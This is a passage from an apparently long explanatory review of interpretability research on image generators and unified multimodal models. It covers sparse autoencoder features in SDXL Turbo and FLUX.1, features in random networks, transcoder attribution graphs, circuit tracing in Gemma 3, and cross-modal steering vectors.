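The selected features came mostly from the block associated with colour and style for changes of colour, material, background and style, and mostly from the detail block for other edits. Few came from the composition block, although it had strong effects when the researchers edited pictures by hand. These counts reflect where the two runs differed, not which block has the most control. Two runs with the same noise and almost the same prompt are likely to share a composition, so few composition features would differ.

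Surkov and colleagues trained the dictionaries on one-step generation, but the dictionaries also reconstructed activations well when SDXL Turbo took four steps and when the original SDXL took 20.

### Features in FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. A few dozen directions contain most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations with low error while representing little besides those directions. When the researchers rescaled the directions to vary equally, fewer than 30% of features were dead.

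A vision-language model described each feature from the pictures that activated it most, then judged which other pictures matched the description. Dictionary features scored better than MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

Dictionaries that learn their directions and dictionaries that use actual activations from the training data as directions had similar scores, but their features differed in an important way. When the researchers looked at the pictures, the learned features more often matched objects such as hats and faces, while the others mostly matched colours, textures and regions.

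Adding a feature during generation often had the expected effect, but only when the prompt was related to it. An anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature from a later layer does little if it doesn't fit the picture that earlier layers have started. Bau and colleagues had found something similar in GANs, where activating door units added a door to a church but not to the sky.

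### Whether a readable feature controls the picture

A feature that responds to something doesn't always help to draw it, as Tarng and colleagues found with smiles in language models. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested the connection between responding and drawing in diffusion transformers.

The researchers first trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two one-step generators, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and how they prepared the activations. Accurate reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an autoencoder's features were useful. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variation in its activations while using only 1.5% of its features. But only 0.5% of the features sampled from it were active in at least 64 different pictures, the minimum the researchers required to interpret a feature.

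To find a feature for an edit, they took the 64 picture patches that activated each feature most, converted them into vectors with SigLIP 2, and averaged the vectors. SigLIP 2 is a network that, like CLIP, gives matching pictures and texts similar vectors, so they could look up the feature whose average was closest to the vector for "red dress". This often found a feature for dresses rather than red, so they also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress", to leave mostly "red".

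During generation, they added the chosen feature's direction only inside the object's outline and kept the prompt and starting noise the same. The benchmark's 1,000 cases covered 100 target properties in ten contexts each. Some prompts did not specify the property, and others specified a conflicting one.

The reference was the full difference between the activations of a run with the original prompt and those of a run with the desired prompt. With the subtraction method, a single feature achieved on average 69% to 82% of the reference's improvement, depending on the generator. The best dictionary for each generator achieved 78% to 86%.

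These figures are somewhat inflated. For each picture, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the highest score, both for the single features and for the reference. SigLIP 2 was also used both to select the features and to score the results. The score still depended on a visible change inside the outline, and the choice of feature clearly mattered. On one generator, subtracting "dress" and its equivalents raised the average improvement from 21.8 to 30.6, compared with 38.8 for the reference.

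Strengthening an edit did not always improve it. With one feature for "red dress", doubling the edit strength nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match. Xu and colleagues think this is because the patches that activate a feature show what it responds to, while side effects depend on what its direction does in later layers.

### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a more basic problem with judging features by how easily someone can describe them. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights.

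A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

A random network can produce readable features because its input already has structure. If the word "red" always enters as the same vector, random layers will usually turn it into similar activations wherever it appears. An autoencoder can then find a feature accurately described as "active on the word red", even though the network has learned nothing.

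The features did differ in how abstract they were. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with random networks and measure how abstract the features are.

They tested only text, but the same concern applies to images, where a feature might just respond to a colour already visible in the input. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reflect such simple properties. Interventions provide some protection because adding a feature can turn a dress red only if later layers use it that way, whereas a description of a feature can be accurate even in a network that generates no images.

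### From features to an attribution graph

Sparse autoencoders identify the features present at one point in the network but don't show how those features produce the ones in the next layer. The MLP in between is the main obstacle, because the effect of one feature on the MLP's output depends on which other features are present.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a network that researchers can interpret. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the residual stream.

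Mazur and colleagues trained separate transcoders for the image and text tokens in the first 16 double-stream blocks of FLUX.1 schnell, the distilled version, which they ran in four steps. They gave each transcoder the denoising step as an extra input because activations change greatly as the noise disappears. Huang and colleagues had already done this with sparse autoencoders on PixArt-α, where it reduced the reconstruction error on new pictures. Without that input, the transcoders for text tokens in FLUX.1 had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. With the same number of active features, transcoders were as accurate as sparse autoencoders or slightly more accurate.

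An attribution graph shows which earlier features caused a chosen feature to activate. Mazur and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They choose a prompt, a denoising step and a target, such as the feature for "red" in one image patch at layer 10.
2. They run the model once and save its activations, attention weights and normalisation factors.
3. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error, so the result for this prompt stays the same.
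4. They hold the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the set of active features fixed. Every remaining step only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds.
5. They compute how much each earlier feature contributes to the target, then repeat this for the most influential of those features, up to 1,000 times. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.
6. They combine copies of the same feature at different positions and remove the least influential features and connections.

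Because step 4 makes the computation linear, the contributions add up exactly before the researchers remove anything:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of its path to the target

input to the target = sum of all contributions + a constant

An earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a path weight of 1.5 contributes 3. If the weight is negative, the earlier feature inhibits the target. The sum also includes contributions from the transcoders' errors and from the original text and image tokens.

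The researchers use a graph to form a hypothesis, then test it by changing features and letting the unmodified later blocks finish the picture. They did most of these tests on sets of prompts and random seeds, and people labelled the results without knowing which intervention had produced them. The interventions were strong: a strength of −30 means that the researchers multiplied a feature's activation by −30, which pushes hard in the opposite direction rather than just removing the feature. The tests are good evidence of what a feature can do, but weaker evidence of how much it does in normal use.

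### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps. On average, text tokens accounted for 89.9% of the influence in the graphs at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The share of connections that ran between text and image fell from 14.9% to 2.0%. All 20 features changed in the same direction.

An experiment that suppressed the features for "cat" in the text tokens supported this. Suppressing them during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, while equally strong suppression during the last two steps removed it from none.

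The image's small share at the start is expected, since the image tokens contain only noise. The small text share at the end understates the prompt's effect on the picture. Each graph covers one step, so anything the text contributed earlier is already part of the partly drawn image and counts as image influence. The calculation also excludes most of the effect of the prompt's summary vector, because it treats that vector's adjustments to the activations as fixed.

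Earlier experiments on other models suggested that generators rely on the prompt mainly at high noise. The graphs show in more detail that influence from early text layers falls sharply over the four steps, while influence from later text layers falls more slowly.

The timing depends on the model. In FLUX.1 dev, the version that takes more steps, the image's share rose from 22.1% to 93.9% over four steps with matching noise levels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it rose only from 8.5% to 63.9%, so that model relied on text for longer.

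### Features that hold a competitor down

Attention maps and lists of active features don't show what a network is suppressing. For example, the graph for a cat feature in FLUX.1 contained a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had many negative connections. Mazur and colleagues suspected that this text feature keeps cat features inactive when the prompt asks for a dog.

The test used 12 scenes with three random seeds each. Reversing the suppressor alone on dog prompts never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in one. Doing both at lower strengths turned the dog into a cat in 13.

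The combined result suggests that the suppressor contributes, but the researchers also changed the strength, from −60 when they suppressed the dog features alone to −20 in the combined test. Perhaps the weaker setting leaves enough of an animal's shape for a cat to replace the dog. Suppressing the dog features at −20 without changing the suppressor would have separated these explanations.

Graphs can also reveal features that help generate an object but don't activate on its name. For "a baseball bat on a table", one group of features was active on "baseball bat", and another was active on related words, such as "batter" and "glove", in other prompts. Over 16 prompts with three seeds each, suppressing the first group removed or replaced the object in 45.8% of pictures. Suppressing the second group kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5%, often leaving a plain wooden stick.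 A search for features that activate on the object's name would have missed the second group.

In another case, two features in neighbouring layers both responded to reflections, and according to the graph, the earlier one was the main source of the later one. Suppressing the earlier feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 pictures and left the water or mirror intact in 38 of them. For the later feature, the surface stayed intact in 18 of 48. Suppressing two features from the earlier layer that ranked as unimportant in the graph changed none of 85 pictures. This control makes the reflection result more convincing than the dog and cat result, because it shows that the effect of strong suppression depends on which feature is suppressed.

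The graphs are less informative about placement. When the prompt put a red house on the left, the graph for "red" included a text feature for "left", and when the prompt put the house on the right, the graph included one for "right". Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable features for location in the image tokens. In the small generators that Wang and colleagues trained, an attention head wrote the location into the image tokens. Transcoders describe only what MLPs do, so they could miss this information if an attention head does the same in FLUX.1.

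### A white stop sign

When someone asks FLUX.1 for "a white stop sign", it usually draws a red one. In the graph for the image feature "red", text features on the words "stop sign" raise its activation because the model associates stop signs with red, while text features for "white" lower it. With made-up numbers, if "stop sign" contributes 5 and "white" contributes −3, the total is 2, so the red feature activates and the sign comes out red.

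Mazur and colleagues tried two corrections on this prompt and on prompts for a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds for each prompt. Suppressing only the red feature corrected a minority of the pictures for each prompt, because the red associations in the text still reached the picture. When they also suppressed three of the text features identified by the graph, between 26 and 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt had the requested colour.

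Changing four features instead of one might have made the difference, whichever features they were. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison in which every method suppressed the red feature and three others, all at a strength of −80. Only the way of choosing the three differed. The table gives the results for eight prompts with 30 seeds each, in per cent:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
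|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| With the three most often active alongside it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| With three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph outperforms the features that tend to be active alongside "red" by 5.4 percentage points, or 13 of 240 pictures, which is not statistically significant. Counting which features occur together may therefore work as well for getting the colour right as a graph that takes 40 minutes to compute.

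The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, 33 compared with 52. Of the 33, 30 came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where the strawberry disappeared with every seed. On the other seven prompts, the graph's features destroyed only three of 210 objects. Mazur and colleagues suggest that redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing the association removes the fruit. With so few prompts, one unusual object can strongly affect the comparison. One person labelled these pictures, and the difference in destroyed objects was smaller when a vision-language model relabelled them.

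Results from two other generators favour the graph more clearly. Among pictures that had the wrong colour without intervention, the graph's features corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1 dev and 65.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while features that occur together corrected 62.7% and 41.4%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects, although in Stable Diffusion they still destroyed 33.3%, compared with 57.6% for features that occur together. Only a vision-language model judged the results in these tests.

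### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph explains why one feature activated at one position and one denoising step, not why the whole image looks as it does. To explain an image of a white stop sign on a road, a researcher would need separate graphs, at several steps, for things such as the sign's colour, its shape and the road.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show that information moved from "stop sign" to an image patch, but it also can't explain why the patch attended to those words. A graph of Wang and colleagues' two-head circuit would likewise include the match that determines where an object goes without explaining it.

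Much of the influence also has no interpretable source. For image features, earlier features account for 46% of the influence in the reduced graphs. Errors account for 30%, partly because the transcoders only approximate the MLPs and partly because the procedure stops before tracing every feature. The original text and image tokens account for 12%, and the rest is lost when the researchers remove weak connections. Graphs for text features are much more complete, with features accounting for 84% of the influence.

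The graphs also cover only the first 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. People judged the interventions by the finished pictures, so those results include the effects of the later blocks, but the graphs don't show what those blocks did.

Finally, the examples don't show how often a graph leads to a useful explanation, because they are not a representative sample. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find cases worth testing. They say they kept graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded, which reduces the risk of reporting only successes.

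### Tracing a model that reads pictures

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to trace how Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter language model with an image encoder, answers questions about pictures. They trained one transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs, using plain text, captioned photographs and questions about pictures.

Their graphs can end at the model's output, because Gemma scores each possible next word. An image generator has no single number for "the picture contains a cat", so Mazur and colleagues had to choose an internal feature as the target and check the picture separately.

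In Gemma, features that combine appearance with meaning appeared only from about layer 20. Earlier features mostly responded to either pictures or text. This agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that image tokens become similar to text only in later layers. FLUX.1's graphs, by contrast, connect text features with image features in its first 16 blocks. This is probably because a generator's image tokens start as noise, so the generator has to use the prompt immediately, whereas Gemma receives a finished picture.

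In their main causal example, Yang and colleagues used pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. The picture of Mars also activated features for a space shuttle, although it showed no shuttle, so the model seems to associate the two.

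The researchers also traced a well-known mistake, in which a model shown a hand with six fingers says the hand has five. The graph suggests that the image encoder mainly conveys "hand", and that hand features in the language model activate features for "five". Visual features for "six" activate about as weakly as those for unrelated numbers. The associations of a familiar object seem to outweigh what is visible, much as "stop sign" outweighs "white" in FLUX.1.

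The evidence for the circuits in Gemma is weaker than for those in FLUX.1. Yang and colleagues judged the effects of their interventions by inspecting individual examples rather than counting successes over many pictures. People also grouped and named the features by hand, partly using attention maps from the image encoder that sometimes failed to mark the relevant region. When Gemma adds 1 and 2 in a picture, visual features for "3" appear in the middle layers, but the researchers found it difficult to tell whether such features do the addition or only represent its result.

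The two studies also differed in how much of the model they replaced. Mazur and colleagues replaced only the MLPs in FLUX.1 whose features they were changing. Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on a copy of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the original model could respond differently wherever a transcoder is inaccurate.

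## Models that interpret and generate images in one network

Of the two tasks of answering questions about images and generating them, Gemma 3 can do only the first and FLUX.1 only the second. A unified model does both in one network. It might use the same internal parts for both tasks or two largely separate sets of parts.

### One set of weights or two

Some unified models process text and images with the same transformer weights. Emu3 predicts both text and image tokens one at a time. Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 also use a shared transformer, but they generate images by removing noise.

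BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 use one set of weights for processing text and another for generating images. At every layer, attention gives the new image access to the text's keys and values.

Even a model that uses all the same weights to interpret and generate images could rely on different heads and neurons for each task. Similarly, the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied use largely separate circuits to answer the same question about text and about a picture.

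### Alignment with text from layer to layer

In *UniFork*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how well image and text representations match at each layer. They used 500 prompts and the kind of nearest-neighbour test that researchers use to compare vision and language models.

The match with the text improved all the way through a model trained only to interpret pictures, but in a model trained only to generate them, it improved in the early layers and then declined. Li and colleagues think this is because the later layers of a generator have to produce fine visual detail, which moves their vectors away from the text.

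The base version of Emu3, trained on both tasks, had nearly the same curve for both, rising and then falling. The curve returned to a steady rise in a version fine-tuned to answer questions, but still fell in one fine-tuned to generate. Because the base model's curve has the shape typical of generation, training on both tasks seems to have changed interpretation more than generation, although the researchers call the curve a compromise.

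The model UniFork uses the same early layers for interpreting and generating images, but separate later layers for each task. In a small comparison based on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, a fully shared model scored 0.28 on the image-generation test GenEval, UniFork scored 0.33 and a generation-only model scored 0.36. UniFork also did slightly better than the fully shared model on three tests of interpretation. UniFork uses about as many parameters for each task as the fully shared model, but it has more in total, so extra capacity could explain part of the gain.

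### When one task harms the other

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs, all starting from Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The models are called "native" because they take in and produce raw pixels, without a pretrained image encoder or autoencoder whose existing knowledge could affect the comparison.

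The shared design sends all text and image tokens through the language model's weights. The design separated by modality sends text through those weights and all image tokens through a new branch whose weights start out random. The design separated by task sends only the noisy image being generated through its own branch, so images given to the model as input go through the same weights as the text.

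The joint models trained on about 78 million examples of interpretation, 159 million of generating images from text and 26.5 million of editing. Each single-task model trained on as much data for its task as the joint models did. In the table, each "one task" row combines the results of two models, one for interpretation and one for generation. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Design | Training | Reading text and diagrams | Visual and spatial questions | Requested content in generated pictures | Predicted human preference |
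|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One task | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| Shared | Both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Separated by modality | One task | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Separated by modality | Both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Separated by task | Both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

With shared weights, joint training slightly improved interpretation but harmed generation. The pictures mainly became less appealing, with predicted preference falling by 16% while the score for requested content barely changed. With weights separated by modality, joint training improved generation but lowered interpretation scores by about 2 to 5 points.

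Wu and colleagues suggest that pretrained language weights favour interpretation, and that generation dominates a branch trained from scratch. The two designs they compare differ in both starting weights and routing, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Separating the weights by task avoided both losses. However, the researchers also trained this model to reconstruct partly hidden pictures, and they did not train single-task versions on the same general data. The table therefore shows that the design works well, but not that either task improved the other.

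The tasks provided each other with useful information even where they competed. In the shared design, probes recovered object classes, outlines and depth more accurately after joint training, particularly from early and middle layers. In the design separated by modality, joint training made the representations of generated pictures more similar to those of their captions.

### When the tasks help each other

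Wu and colleagues next used the task-separated design to study tasks that rely on the same knowledge. Training a model to draw and edit geometric diagrams as well as solve geometry problems raised its score on the Geometry3K test from 59.9% to 65.4%. Training on written descriptions of the same diagrams and edits raised it to 63.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require drawing. Descriptions helped slightly more than drawing on a second geometry test, but drawing helped more on two general mathematics tests.

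Training a model both to write SVG code for icons and to draw icons from SVG code improved its performance on both tasks. The score rose from 80.6 to 81.7 for writing code and from 80.2 to 86.5 for drawing. The jointly trained model was also better at answering questions about what a piece of code would draw when it wasn't shown the picture. When it drew from code, its estimate of the picture had recognisable outlines after one denoising step.

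In a third case, spatial reasoning, joint training raised the average on nine tests from 57.2% to 59.0% and made the model better at generating a missing view of a scene. Wu and colleagues conclude that interpretation and generation improve each other when they require the same knowledge. To establish this, they would also have to show that the same amount of training on unrelated image generation helps less.

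A single network also did slightly better than a separate planner and editor on edits that require reasoning. A model that worked out an indirect request and then edited the picture scored 18.9 on one benchmark and 68.3 on another. The separate planner and editor, trained from the same starting model, scored 16.7 and 66.5.

### Drawing a picture from a word in a question

These training experiments do not identify what passes from the text to the generator. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, used the generator itself to find out. Several unified models correctly answer "Africa" when asked on which continent the biggest land animal lives, without mentioning an elephant. The researchers' method, the V-Lens, tests whether the activations already contain one:

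1. Run the model on the question and save the vector for "animal" at one layer.
2. Start a separate request, "a photo of a thing", and replace the vector for "thing" at a chosen layer with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish the request with its own image generator.

Vectors from different layers have different averages and spreads, so the researchers adjust the saved vector before inserting it:

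new vector = μ + s · Dx / ‖Dx‖

Here x is the saved vector minus the average vector of its original layer. D multiplies each number in x by the ratio of its usual spread in the new layer to its usual spread in the old one. μ is the new layer's average, and s is the usual distance from that average. Suppose x is (6, 2) and the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Then Dx is (3, 4), which has length 5. If s is 10, the method doubles Dx to (6, 8) and adds it to μ. The averages, the ratios and s come from ordinary text, so nobody has to train a decoder.

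The researchers tested BAGEL, Show-o2, SenseNova-U1, HunyuanImage-3.0 and the autoregressive model Liquid on 16 such questions. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without naming the object. Applied to the last word of the description, the V-Lens drew the unnamed object for at least two-thirds of these questions in each model. A sixth model, Janus-Pro, answered only six questions correctly, and the lens drew the object for four of them.

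On a larger set of new questions, the method succeeded less often, in 15 of 30 cases in Show-o2, 10 of 35 in BAGEL and 8 of 39 in SenseNova-U1. A case counted as a success if the method worked at any of several layers and at either of two words. When the researchers put only the word into the drawing request, without its vector from the question, the three models drew the object 2, 0 and 1 times. The question's context therefore accounts for most of the successes, though the lens misses many objects.

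Whether the object appears also depends on the layer. Just before Show-o2 gave its answer, the lens drew the object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27, the last layer. The lens still worked at layer 27, since it could draw objects named in plain sentences there.

### Controls for context and the effect on answers

A stricter test used pairs of questions whose descriptions end in the same word. For example, a description of an elephant and one of a walrus can both end in "tusks", and the lens had to produce an image of the right animal for both. It did so in just 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, depending on the model, and only Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 were clearly above chance.

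Words with two meanings gave much stronger results. In a sentence that mentioned both a furry bat and a baseball bat, the lens had to draw each one from the matching occurrence of "bat". Averaged over two sentence orders, it did this for 11.5 to 15 of 20 words across the six models, compared with about 6 to 7.5 expected by chance. Three vision-language models judged the pictures without seeing the sentences, and human raters agreed with them at least 88% of the time.

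None of this shows that the model used the elephant to reach "Africa". Braun and colleagues looked for a connection between pictures and answers by training small additional weights in Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0. After a story about white bread in a toaster, they trained the vector for "bread" to produce a picture of brown toast. After a story in which the bread stayed in its bag, they trained it to produce white bread. This training did not use the text answers. The table gives the results for 80 stories, in per cent, counting an answer as correct only if it stayed correct when the researchers reversed the two options:

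| Model | Pictures used in training | Correct answers | Correct V-Lens pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | None | 36.3 | 52.5 |
| Show-o2 | Right | 49.6 | 73.3 |
| Show-o2 | Wrong | 34.6 | 27.1 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | None | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Right | 50.8 | 64.6 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Wrong | 47.5 | 45.8 |

Training Show-o2 with the right pictures improved its answers. After training with the wrong pictures, it generated half as many correct pictures, but its answers were hardly worse. If the answers depended directly on the pictured state, they should have become wrong much more often. In HunyuanImage-3.0, even training with the wrong pictures improved the answers. The test stories were also used in training, so the gains may not extend to new stories.

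In a separate experiment, the researchers copied the trained vectors for the subject word into the original Show-o2. The number of correct answers rose from 41 of 56 to between 47 and 49, so these vectors affect the answer. But the researchers copied the whole vectors, so the improvement may have come from something other than the information visible in the picture.

BAGEL's results with pronouns are a further reason for caution. In texts such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", BAGEL could usually name the object that "it" referred to, but the lens rarely drew that object. Training raised the lens's success on new pairs of texts from 2% to 86% but did not improve BAGEL's answers. The share of texts for which BAGEL named the right object went from 78% to 74%.

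A more direct test would be to replace the vectors for "animal" with those from a question about a kangaroo. If the answer changed from "Africa" to "Australia", and the change depended on the part of the vectors that produces the picture, the model would be using the pictured animal to answer.

### Steering text and pictures with the same vector

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's activations along one direction has the same effect on the text and the images it generates. The tests used UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion), which generate text and image tokens in sequence with fully shared weights.

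To build a text vector for emotion, they took 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They subtracted the activations of each pair's last word and averaged the differences. To build an image vector, they edited pictures to make each subject happier or sadder, averaged the activations over all tokens in each picture, and did the same subtraction. During generation, they added the vector to every new token in a range of layers:

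new activation = activation + α · v

The vector v has length 1, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. A vector built from text can be applied to image tokens without adjustment, and one built from images can be applied to text tokens in the same way.

A language model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and judged which was, for example, happier. The researchers combined its judgements over a range of strengths into a score, then divided the score of the transferred vector by that of a vector built in the same medium as the output. If the transferred vector scores 0.6 and the other 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. The table gives the averages over the three models and several ranges of layers:

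| Concept | Text vector used on pictures | Image vector used on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Ratios above 1 arise because image vectors steered pictures poorly in Emu3.5 and Liquid (0.44 and 0.43 in the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR), not because text vectors are unusually good at controlling pictures. The results for UniAR are easier to interpret. In its middle layers, transferred vectors achieved on average 84% of the normal effect on pictures and 74% on text.

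Some vectors for properties specific to one medium also affected the other. A vector for formal language gave people in pictures more formal clothes, and one for low image resolution made text shorter and added mentions of blurriness. A vector for camera angle worked well on pictures but never changed the word the model predicted next.

The vectors for left and right failed almost everywhere, but this is weak evidence about transfer because they rarely worked even in their own medium. The method may be unsuitable for placement because it averages over the whole picture and then adds the same vector to every image token. The relation head in Wang and colleagues' small generators instead gave different scores to different parts of the canvas.

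### Partial sharing and the models studied

In UniAR's middle layers, text and images occupy separate regions, but some differences within those regions run in similar directions. The average representation of happy pictures was more than ten times closer to that of sad pictures than to that of happy sentences. Yet the direction from sad to happy was similar for pictures and sentences, with a cosine of 0.47, where random directions would give between about −0.03 and 0.03.

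Similar directions can't fully explain the transfer, because many of Emu3.5's vectors transferred even though its text and image vectors were almost at right angles for every concept except colour. UniAR's better results may also come partly from its image tokens, which are derived from an encoder already aligned with language, whereas those of Emu3.5 and Liquid come from training to reconstruct pixels.

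The evidence fits partial sharing between text and images better than full sharing or none. A vector built from sentences can make a drawn face happier, which would be hard to explain if the two systems were separate. But Zeng and colleagues cite research in which editing a fact in a model's text mostly did not change its pictures, as it should if everything were shared. They also cite an earlier study, mainly of BAGEL, in which text vectors transferred well to pictures but image vectors had little effect on text. The results may not conflict, because BAGEL has separate weights for drawing and that study tested short answers rather than free writing.

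Separate weights do not isolate the tasks either, since the generators in BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 can draw objects from the vectors of words in a question. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a model's design how much two tasks share, and have to test it for each kind of information.

All the unified models in these studies have public weights or were trained by the researchers, and the experiments generated still images, not video. None of the studies examined the inside of a closed commercial generator. Zeng and colleagues note that some proprietary systems also generate images within a language model, but outsiders can't copy activations or add vectors without access to the network. A company can run such experiments on its own models, as in Tarng and colleagues' research on Anthropic's language models, although those models draw by writing characters or code.
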